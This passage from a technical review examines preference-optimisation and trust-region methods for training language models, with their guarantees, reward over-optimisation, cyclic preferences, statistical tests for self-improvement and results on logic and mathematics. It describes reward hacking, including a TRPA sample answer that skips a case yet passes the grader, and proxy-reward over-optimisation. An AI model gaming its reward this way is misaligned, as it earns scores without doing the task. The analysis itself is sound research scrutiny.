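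*BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps the DPO loss but uses the model that generated the current pairs as the reference. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with BPO beat the human-written summary 89.5% of the time (standard deviation 1.4 points), averaged over three random seeds. DPO with equally fresh data and a fixed reference won 77.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.4 points). The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so this is evidence about that model's scores more than about human preferences.

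BPO has no theorem guaranteeing improvement. The 89.5% result also comes from replacing the reference model at every step, so every margin is zero when the algorithm computes the gradient. The parameter $\beta$ then only scales the gradient, and the loss does not limit the step. The paper reports that frequent replacement can make training unstable and addresses this by training five small sets of add-on weights and merging them.

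Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, address the responses that Proposition 1 leaves out. They split the DPO loss into a term that uses the labels and a regulariser that doesn't, so the regulariser can cover unlabelled responses. At the optimum of the full version, if one exists, all unlabelled responses have the same probabilities relative to one another as they do under the reference.

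That full version would require a sum over every possible response, so the practical method treats all unlabelled responses as one. This discourages updates that lower the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses, because the lost probability would increase the combined total for the unlabelled ones. But it doesn't restrict how probability moves among the unlabelled responses. In the four-response example above, the two unlabelled responses have a combined probability of 0.9 before and after the update, so the regulariser is zero even though one of them has lost all its probability.

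## Which quantity improves: loss, reward, win rate or human judgement

If an update is guaranteed to improve one of preference loss, learned reward, win rate or human judgement, further assumptions are needed to guarantee that it improves the other three.

The loss is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss). They measured win rate by having GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little or no relation to how accurately the implicit reward ranked the test pairs. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss predicted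 win rate no better. The main results for P²O and PKTO are also implicit-reward accuracies, so these findings weaken them.

### How much a learned reward can certify

Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward and $r$ the true one, and suppose the average of $\hat r$ is within $e$ of the average of $r$ on the old policy's responses and also on the new policy's. If the average learned reward rises by $g$, then

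$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[r]\ \ge\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\hat r]-e\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\hat r]+e\big)=g-2e$$

In the worst case, the reward model underrates the old policy by $e$ and overrates the new one by $e$. With $e=0.1$, a measured gain must exceed 0.2 to guarantee any true gain.

These errors don't add up over a run. If ten rounds each gain 0.05 in learned reward, no single round is certain to have helped, but the whole run has gained at least $0.5-0.2=0.3$. This bound holds only if the error on the last policy's responses is still at most 0.1, which is unlikely because training moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores too highly.

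As with inaccurate advantages, smaller steps don't solve the problem, because they shrink the gain along with the error.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how learned reward diverges from true quality. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised the policy against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

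As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $u$ and $v$ constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(u-vd),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(u-v\log d)$$

On these curves, best-of-$n$ loses its entire gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, and PPO does so at $e^2\approx7.4$ times.

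Simple noise can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score. The gold score would rise by less than the proxy score, and by half as much if the two variances were equal. Some of the proxy's errors must therefore be different, such as a systematic bias toward a feature that the gold model doesn't reward.

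Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model. At the loosest settings of $\beta$, win rates peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. IPO was less prone to this decline and showed little or none at 6.9 billion parameters. Preferred responses also became less likely during training. As their probability fell, win rates first improved and then got worse.

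More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the average gain is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\big\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term appears because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by at most $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average. If $p$ is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a budget of only 6.4 nats, and ten times as many comparisons add 2.3 nats.

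Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for sharply diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training one, and they again used a reward model as the judge.

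The theory of Aouad and colleagues explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the comparisons, so expected true reward equals expected proxy reward, and optimising the proxy further never lowers expected true reward. Ordinary reward models don't have this property.

### What a per-step limit can do

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty toward the initial policy didn't change the gold score PPO reached at a given KL divergence from that policy, so the penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also note that PPO's own restraint on moving away from a recent policy makes this divergence grow much more slowly. That restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they don't know why.

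A per-step limit delays over-optimisation but doesn't correct the reward model. Without a penalty toward the initial policy, total KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If each update moves 0.01 nats in the same direction, 50 updates add up to about 25 nats. With a cap 100 times tighter, the total still reaches 25 nats by the 500th update. Developers can use the delay to measure true quality or collect new labels, but they can't tell from the limit alone when true quality has peaked.

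### Beating the last policy is not always progress

A win rate seems closer to human judgement than a learned reward does, but it counts narrow and large wins equally. Suppose all of the old policy's responses have a reward of 0, while 90% of the new policy's responses have a reward of 0.5 and the other 10% have a reward of −10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new policy wins 56% of comparisons with the old one, even though its average reward is 0.55 lower.

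Policies can beat one another in a circle even when every response has a fixed reward. Suppose three policies each choose at random among their own three responses, with rewards of (20, 40, 90) for the first policy, (10, 60, 80) for the second and (30, 50, 70) for the third. If the response with the higher reward always wins, the first policy beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each 56% of the time.

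Preferences over the responses themselves may also have no consistent ranking. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues study repeated rounds of IPO under such preferences. The exponent $a$ again sets how much of the latest policy goes into the reference, and $\lambda$ is the share of compared responses that come from the latest policy, with the rest from a fixed source. If $w_k(y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from that mixture, an exact round gives

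$$\pi_{k+1}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_k(y)^{a}\,\pi_0(y)^{1-a}\,e^{w_k(y)/\beta}$$

With $a=\lambda=1$, the new policy maximises its win rate against the previous policy minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between them. An unchanged policy would have a win rate of exactly $\tfrac12$, so by the same argument as for exact iterative DPO, the new policy has a win rate of at least $\tfrac12+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$ against the previous one.

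Now suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. Six exact rounds starting from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with $\beta=0.1$ give these win rates, in percent. The last column is for the opponent that does best against that policy.

| Round | Policy (A, B, C) | Against previous | Against start | Against worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | – | 50.0 | 46.0 |
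| 1 | (0.57, 0.15, 0.28) | 51.3 | 51.3 | 41.7 |
| 2 | (0.38, 0.07, 0.55) | 53.2 | 52.5 | 43.9 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.08, 0.80) | 54.1 | 53.0 | 36.3 |
| 4 | (0.02, 0.26, 0.71) | 53.8 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| 5 | (0.01, 0.70, 0.29) | 58.2 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| 6 | (0.01, 0.93, 0.05) | 54.7 | 44.6 | 32.4 |

Every policy beats the one before it, yet the last one loses to the policy that training started from.

Chen and colleagues work out when this happens. Let each response beat the next in the cycle with probability $\tfrac12+c$, and let the original reference and the fixed source both be uniform. The policy that gives all three responses equal probability then stays put, but small deviations from it grow if

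$$a^2+\frac{c^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

The left-hand side is the square of the factor by which a small deviation grows each round. At $a=1$ it exceeds 1 for every $\beta$, provided some of the compared responses come from the latest policy, so smaller steps slow the cycling but can't stop it. At $a=0.5$, $\lambda=1$ and $c=0.2$, deviations grow only if $\beta$ is below 0.13.

They also prove that the policies converge, for any preferences, if $a+\lambda N/2\beta<1$, where $N$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of preference probabilities with ½ subtracted from each entry. In the same example, this condition requires $\beta$ above 0.35. Keeping more of the original reference, drawing more comparisons from a fixed source and raising $\beta$ all make convergence easier to guarantee.

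In simulations on 118 cyclic sets of preferences built from human ratings, oscillations grew on average as $a$ or $\lambda/\beta$ increased. But the researchers compared each pair of responses on a randomly chosen quality, which can create cycles, so the simulations don't show how often people's overall preferences are cyclic.

### What game-theoretic methods guarantee

When no response is best, a Nash equilibrium is a more sensible target. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives each response a probability of one third. The policies in the table circle around it, so their average can be better than any one of them. The average of all seven, (0.23, 0.36, 0.41), wins at least 46.3% of the time against any opponent. This is slightly better than the starting policy's worst case and much better than the worst cases of the other six.

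A standard bound for updates of this form makes the idea precise. After $K$ exact rounds with $a=\lambda=1$, no opponent's win rate against the average policy exceeds 50% by more than

$$\frac{\beta\log(1/p_{\min})}{K}+\frac{1}{8\beta}$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any response. At $\beta=0.1$ the second term alone is 1.25, so the bound is useless. To bring the total down to 5 percentage points from this starting policy takes about 320 rounds at $\beta=5$. For a language model, $p_{\min}$ is tiny and the bound needs far more rounds.

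Li and colleagues, who analyse self-play as a game between the model and a learned reward, also measure convergence for the average of all the policies. Direct Nash Optimization has a broadly similar guarantee of convergence on average. To use the average policy, developers would have to keep every past policy and pick one at random for each prompt, because averaging the networks' parameters generally gives a different policy.

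### Testing an update before accepting it

Developers can test the result of training instead of proving anything about the training method. They train a candidate policy in any way they like, compare it with the current policy on held-out data, and switch only if the candidate is convincingly better. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, introduced an algorithm of this type for reinforcement learning from recorded data. The user chooses a performance level and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most $\delta$. If the chosen level is the current policy's performance, this becomes an improvement guarantee.

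For a language model, both policies could answer $n$ independently chosen prompts while people pick the better answer each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the candidate wins a share $\hat w$ of these comparisons, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{true win rate}\ \ge\ \hat w-\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

An observed win rate of 52% excludes 50% at 95% confidence if the number of comparisons $n$ is at least $\log 20/(2\times0.02^2)$, or about 3,750. The usual normal approximation needs only about 1,700, but it isn't exact. A candidate whose true win rate is 52% would fail the 3,750-comparison test about half the time, because its observed rate falls below 52% that often. For the candidate to pass 95% of the time, the test would need about 10,500 comparisons.

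This test requires a fixed measure of performance, but not a trust region or a limit on drift. With enough comparisons, a test against the previous policy would accept all six updates in the cyclic example. Developers could instead compare the candidate and the previous policy with the same fixed opponent and require the candidate to have the higher win rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying an observed difference of two percentage points would then take about 15,000 prompts, with two comparisons for each prompt.

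The guarantee also applies only to the preferences of whoever did the judging. If an automated judge's win rates can differ from people's by two percentage points, an observed win rate of 52% does not guarantee that people prefer the updated model, however many comparisons the judge makes.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, use a held-out test in preference training. They train one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. They optimise helpfulness under a pessimistic limit on cost, then use held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the policy's average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and developers can go back to the base model.

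This certifies only that the learned cost stays within a limit, not that the policy has improved or that human judges would agree. The limit is hard to interpret because the cost model is trained only on comparisons, which would fit equally well if a constant were added to every cost for a given prompt. Testing whether the new policy has a lower learned cost than the old one on the same prompts would avoid this problem, since the constants would cancel.

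### The cost of repeated tests

Each test can wrongly accept a harmful update, so the risk of at least one such error grows with repeated tests. The 2015 paper stated that the probability of such an error over $k$ repetitions is at most $2\delta$. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$ in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\delta=0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 repetitions.

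Dividing the allowed error among the rounds solves this problem. For an overall error probability of 5% over 20 rounds, each test can use 0.25%. Detecting a two-point lead then takes about 7,500 comparisons per round, twice as many as for a single test, or 150,000 in total. If the objective stays fixed and the error probabilities for the rounds add up to no more than the overall limit, then with high probability performance never falls during the run. *SGM* (2025) reaches this conclusion for systems that modify themselves.

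This calculation assumes new test prompts in every round. If developers reuse the same ones, later candidates may be adapted to them, and the ordinary test is no longer valid. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, handle this by revealing only whether each candidate passed, and then allowing for every possible sequence of earlier decisions. With one candidate per round and an overall error probability of $\alpha$, the test in round $t$ after $q$ acceptances gets an allowance of

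$$\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(q+1)(q+2)\binom{t-1}{q}}$$

For $\alpha=0.05$, this is about $2.4\times10^{-10}$ in round 20 after five acceptances. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a two-point lead would then take about 27,700 comparisons. Reusing prompts makes sense when a program can grade the answers. When people judge them, each new policy's responses need new labels, so reuse saves only the prompts, and fresh prompts with 7,500 labels per round would be cheaper.

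Sun and colleagues tested their method on a language model that proposed changes to a program for classifying land cover. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, with 2,000 evaluation examples, accepting whichever candidate scored best produced about 390 acceptances, of which 75 were false. Their method produced about 96, none of them false. Avoiding false acceptances didn't increase the final improvement here, which was 7.04 percentage points for the simple rule and 7.02 for their method. Splitting the error budget evenly over all possible tests also avoided false acceptances, but it improved the program by only 2.35 points.

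A weaker guarantee can make it easier to accept useful updates. The TRUST method in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower performance by at least a chosen amount. In experiments where agents revised their own prompts and tools, harmful updates averaged 2.78% of those accepted, compared with 45.59% when any higher validation score was enough for acceptance. The proof assumes a known limit on the bias from reusing validation tasks. The guarantee also permits many small losses. With a tolerance of one percentage point, 20 accepted updates could together lower performance by almost 20 points without any of them counting as an error.

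## Evidence from logic and mathematics

A trust region should be most likely to help on logic puzzles and mathematics problems, because a short program can check each answer. Training can then reward correct answers directly, without a learned reward model whose errors grow as the policy moves. The experiments give good evidence that limiting each update can prevent collapse, but mixed evidence that it raises final accuracy. None tests whether every update improves the model.

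### A trust region for preference pairs

Su, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Preference Approximation*, adapted online DPO to reasoning tasks. In their method, TRPA, the model writes eight responses to each problem, and a program sorts them into four levels, from badly formatted to well formatted and correct. Responses from different levels form preference pairs. If $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ are the values of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred and rejected responses, training minimises

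$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta_w(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss, except that the coefficient $\beta_w$ is $N$ times larger when the preferred response is correct than when it is only better formatted. Su and colleagues call this change KTPO, after Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people react differently to gains and losses. The second term is the trust-region penalty, whose gradient is zero at $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so it can affect only the second and later updates on each batch.

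Su and colleagues claim that TRPA guarantees monotonic improvement, but their theorem is about how well the policy fits the preference labels, not how many problems it solves. They also replace the theorem's penalty, which is proportional to the square root of the largest KL divergence, with the average KL divergence, which is much smaller for small steps.

### Results on Knights and Knaves

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which from their statements. Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,500 puzzles with three to seven people. Training took 7,200 steps on four A100 GPUs, with four puzzles per step, so each puzzle appeared about six times. The model generated about 230,000 responses in total.

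The main comparison is with Logic-RL, a reward-based method. TRPA uses Logic-RL's grading rules, and Su and colleagues matched the total number of responses between the two methods. The table gives the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. TRPA's training data did not include puzzles with two or eight people.

| People | Before training | Logic-RL | TRPA | o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
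| 3 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.191 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.935 |

Training clearly worked. TRPA and Logic-RL average 0.96 and 0.95 on puzzles with two to six people, so TRPA's lead comes almost entirely from puzzles with seven and eight. The scores are in whole percentage points, which would fit a test set of 100 puzzles of each size. If that is the number used, TRPA's 19-point lead over Logic-RL at eight people is more than three standard errors, while its three-point lead over o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, is less than one.

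TRPA's four levels serve the same purpose as a reward, so any loophole in the grading rules remains, although Su and colleagues also argue that having no reward function eliminates reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task). One of the paper's sample answers shows a mild case of reward hacking. The trained model states that Henry may be a knight or a knave, but works through only the first possibility and stops when it finds no contradiction. The final answer is correct, so a program that checks the format and the answer would accept it, even though the model never ruled out the alternative.

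### Results on mathematics

For mathematics, Su and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for 8,000 steps on about 40,300 problems, roughly 0.8 passes through the data. They limited responses to 8,192 tokens. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

| Benchmark | Before training | TRPA |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Olympiad Bench | 0.47 | 0.55 |
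| MATH 500 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Minerva Math | 0.35 | 0.36 |

The largest gain is 14 percentage points on AIME 2024, or about four of its 30 competition problems. The average gain on the other benchmarks is 4.5 points.

Part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit. Without TRPA training, the same distilled model scored 0.56 on AIME and 0.93 on MATH 500 when given a 32,000-token limit. The TRPA-trained model matched it on one benchmark and scored six points lower on the other. The mathematics table also has no GRPO or online DPO run from the same starting model, so it can't show whether the trust region contributed to the gain.

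### What the TRPA ablations isolate

The evidence about individual components comes from training curves for four methods on the logic puzzles. TRPA finished near o3-mini-high's level, and GRPO finished near that of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 0.807. TRPA without KTPO finished below GRPO, although it still had the KL penalty. If those levels are the averages in the paper's main table, removing KTPO lowered TRPA's average by at least 13 points. The GRPO run was about eight points below Logic-RL's published result, so it isn't the strongest reward-based baseline available.

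No run removes only the KL penalty. That would require KTPO without the penalty, and the four methods don't include this combination:

| Method | Penalty toward $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | Larger $\beta$ for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| TRPA | yes | yes |
| TRPA without KTPO | yes | no |
| Online DPO | no | no |
| GRPO | reward-based | reward-based |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of the KL penalty, but Su and colleagues compare online DPO only with the full method. They credit the penalty with making the full method's responses shorter than online DPO's. TRPA without KTPO has the same penalty, yet its responses were longer than GRPO's midway through training.

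The entropy curves also provide little support for the penalty. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Late in training, it stayed between 0.01 and 0.1 for both TRPA and online DPO, which Su and colleagues regard as a sign of stability. With the penalty but without KTPO, it ranged up to 0.3. Online DPO, which has no trust region, was therefore as steady as full TRPA on this measure and steadier than the version with the penalty alone.

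KTPO may be less asymmetric than its name suggests. Su and colleagues observe that responses to the same prompt usually fall into two adjacent levels. Once the model has learned the format, nearly every pair therefore contains one correct and one incorrect response and gets the larger coefficient. Removing KTPO then amounts to training with a $\beta$ that is $N$ times smaller. At small margins, this also makes the preference gradient $N$ times weaker relative to the KL penalty, so the run without KTPO, which did worse, was the one where the penalty had more relative weight. Online DPO with the larger $\beta$ throughout would be a simple control.

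Mao and colleagues tested CPPO's limit on prefix divergence with a cleaner design. They gave CPPO and DPPO the same estimate of token divergence and the same threshold scale for each model, to isolate the effect of the prefix limit. An equivalent test of TRPA would compare two runs that differ only in whether $\lambda$ is zero, repeated with several random seeds. Su and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs.

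DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and Su and colleagues say that TRPA avoids this. In their plot for three-person puzzles, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ rose for both kinds of response until about step 1,600, then kept rising for preferred responses and fell for rejected ones. But if the model wrote these responses during training, the responses being averaged changed as the model did. The average of this log-ratio over a policy's own responses is its KL divergence from the reference. The early rise in both curves may therefore reflect drift from the reference, and the plot doesn't show how the probability of any particular response changed.

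### Online DPO without a trust region

Su and colleagues were partly motivated by *Online-DPO-R1*, a 2025 blog post that they cite as showing that online DPO performs worse than PPO on reasoning tasks. They suggest that, in theory, this happens because online DPO's loss isn't minimised at the RLHF optimum. Their argument includes the loss's gradient through the sampling of responses, which training code normally leaves out. If the sampled responses are held fixed, as in TRPA's own loss, online DPO's gradient is zero at the RLHF optimum when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

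A larger comparison found no such deficit. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition and textbook problems. A program marked each answer right or wrong. DPO learned from pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, each chosen at random, while GRPO used the marks as rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent, where $s$ is again the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the responses.

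| Method | MATH 500 | NuminaMath test | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Refreshing the responses every 100 steps raised the MATH 500 score about five points above that of offline DPO. Refreshing them more often produced no clear further gain. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points, while GRPO's score varied by 2.4 points depending on the number of responses per problem. The paper's standard errors come from 50 sampled answers per problem, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

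None of these methods had a trust region in the TRPO sense. The researchers ran GRPO with a single update per batch and without probability ratios, so there were no ratios to clip. DPO at $s=100$ trained on responses up to 99 updates old, with no correction for their age and no cap on the distance from the model that wrote them. It still did as well as the fully online methods. This is the clearest case in which removing the constraint did not hurt performance, although it covers only one starting model at a low learning rate.

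The paper describes the similarity between online DPO and GRPO as surprising, but a short calculation accounts for much of it. In the mathematics runs, online DPO refreshed its reference model along with the generator. At $s=1$ the reference is therefore the current policy, and every margin is zero when the algorithm computes the gradient. Let a prompt have $n$ responses, a share $p$ of them correct. Write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the correct and incorrect responses. A randomly chosen pair then gives, on average,

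$$\text{online DPO: }\ \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

The version of GRPO in these experiments uses the reward minus the group's mean as the advantage, which is $1-p$ for a correct response and $-p$ for an incorrect one. Adding up over the group gives

$$\text{GRPO: }\ np(1-p)\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

For every prompt, the two methods push the model in the same direction. They differ in how they weight prompts, since DPO treats all prompts with mixed results alike and GRPO gives more weight to those that the model solves about half the time. With eight responses, GRPO's weight is 2 if four are correct and 0.875 if only one is. (GRPO also had a small penalty for drift from the reference.)

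The calculation is consistent with two of the paper's other results. Averaging the DPO loss over every correct–incorrect pair, which removes the randomness in choosing a single pair, made no substantial difference, and neither did adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss.

### What kept online DPO stable

Online DPO was unstable in some configurations. When the researchers kept the original reference model throughout training on mathematics, response lengths collapsed and validation reward fell. Faster training also made collapse more likely. They attribute the problem to the data, because the model's shorter responses were initially more likely to be correct than its longer ones. Unstable runs ended up producing extremely short answers.

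Refreshing the reference protected this run even though it allows more total drift, contrary to a simple view of constraints. With a fixed dataset, however, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that training became unstable if they replaced the reference more often than every 16 steps. The difference may arise because, with fresh responses, the training data can adjust when the model starts to go wrong.

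Training also depended on a small constant in Adam, the standard algorithm for updating the parameters. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size plus this constant. If the constant is tiny, parameters keep changing by nearly the full step size even when the gradient is close to zero and mostly noise. The researchers saw frequent sudden divergence in DPO training and found that a larger constant made it rarer. They used $10^{-4}$ in the mathematics runs, compared with $10^{-8}$ in the chat runs. The larger constant limits the size of updates in practice, but the limit is on changes in parameters rather than probabilities, so the trust-region theorems don't apply to it.

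The tolerance for old responses also depended on the task. In training on ordinary chat requests, with a learned reward model and different settings, $s=100$ was too unstable to use. Online DPO on chat prompts raised the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 32.0% to 62.8%, but lowered its accuracy on MATH 500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Limiting each update might have slowed both changes, but nothing in the chat reward would have discouraged the loss of mathematical accuracy.

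### Replacing clipping with a KL limit

Reward-based training gives better evidence about the constraint itself, because researchers can change the constraint without changing the rest of the algorithm. *TROLL* does this by replacing PPO's clipping with a cap of 0.05 nats on the KL divergence at each token.

When the new next-token distribution exceeds the cap, the algorithm projects it back to the nearest permitted distribution. The projected distribution is a geometric mixture of the old and new ones, with just enough of the old one to satisfy the cap. The algorithm uses it to compute the probability ratio in the training objective. Gradients pass through the projection, so the token continues to contribute to learning, unlike a clipped token. An extra term pulls the network toward the projected distribution. To save memory, the algorithm keeps only the most likely tokens at each position,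 usually five to ten, which together hold 99.999% of the probability.

The main experiments trained models on 16,893 mathematics problems with five reward-based algorithms that estimate advantages in different ways. The baseline clipped ratios at 0.2. Both versions used the same learning rate and batch sizes, with eight responses per problem. The table gives final accuracy, in percent, on seven mathematics benchmarks, including MATH 500 and AIME.

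| Algorithm | Qwen3-8B, clipping | Qwen3-8B, TROLL | Qwen2.5-7B, clipping | Qwen2.5-7B, TROLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 55.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 |
| Dr.GRPO | 54.9 | 54.6 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| PPO | 50.8 | 59.1 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 52.0 | 57.8 | 31.1 | 34.4 |
| GSPO | 0.0 | 58.0 | 12.7 | 33.3 |

Excluding GSPO, the average gain is 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains range from 3.0 to 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and from −0.3 to 8.3 for Qwen3-8B, where clipping did as well as the KL limit for GRPO and Dr.GRPO. On 1,024 held-out problems from the same source as the training data, TROLL scored higher in all eight of these comparisons, by 2.1 to 11.3 points. At that sample size, a difference between two models has a standard error of about two points. The table of final scores has no error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

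With GRPO, TROLL also beat clipping for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with TROLL almost matched the 14-billion-parameter model trained with clipping. On programming problems, the gains were 7 to 18 percentage points.

GSPO's collapse is the most dramatic result in the table but also the least fair comparison. GSPO uses a single length-normalised ratio for the whole response, so the appropriate clipping range is much narrower than for a per-token ratio. The paper lists 0.2 as the clipping value for all its experiments unless it states otherwise. At that setting, a 1,000-token response could become about $10^{79}$ times as likely before clipping took effect. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, which clips a similar quantity, used far narrower limits. GSPO with clipping at 0.2 was therefore close to unconstrained, and its failure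 is better evidence that some constraint is needed than that this particular one is.

### Which part of the constraint matters

TROLL and clipping restrained roughly the same share of tokens, so the gains did not come from restraining more of them. Unlike clipping, TROLL measures change over the whole distribution instead of one sampled token, keeps the gradient when a token exceeds the limit, and pulls the network back. The experiments change all three together, so they don't separate their effects.

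In a test on a Qwen3 model, a tighter KL cap slowed learning but led to the same final accuracy, while a looser one lowered final accuracy. Larger batches, which make later updates rely on older responses, made clipping perform worse but had little effect on TROLL. In the paper's tests, GPG, a method without clipping, was unstable by itself but performed about as well as GRPO with TROLL once the projection was added.

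This seems to conflict with the success of unconstrained GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. One likely reason is that TROLL's experiments train on older data. They divide each set of responses into eight batches, so seven of the eight updates use responses from a slightly older model, whereas the unconstrained GRPO runs generated new responses after every update. Çağatan and colleagues' finding that GRPO collapsed after too many passes over the same batch fits this explanation. A limit on each step helps most when training reuses old data, which is the situation the trust-region bound describes.

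*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* extends the comparison to a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and reports accuracy on AIME 2024. DPPO, which blocks updates according to an estimate of the divergence, learned faster and more stably than the GRPO baselines. It did so without rollout routing replay, which makes the training software send each token through the same subnetworks that the generation software used. The theory alone can't explain this result, because DPPO's thresholds are far too loose for its bound to guarantee improvement.

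Later papers examine what happens at the edge of the trust region. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) argues that DPPO cuts the gradient off abruptly at its threshold and doesn't correct tokens that have moved beyond it. Its method, DRPO, keeps DPPO's measure of divergence but replaces the cut-off with a smooth penalty. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) separates two tests in every such rule: whether the policy is already too far away, and whether the next update would take it further. Newer methods use a better measure of distance for the first test but still rely on the sampled token's ratio for the second.

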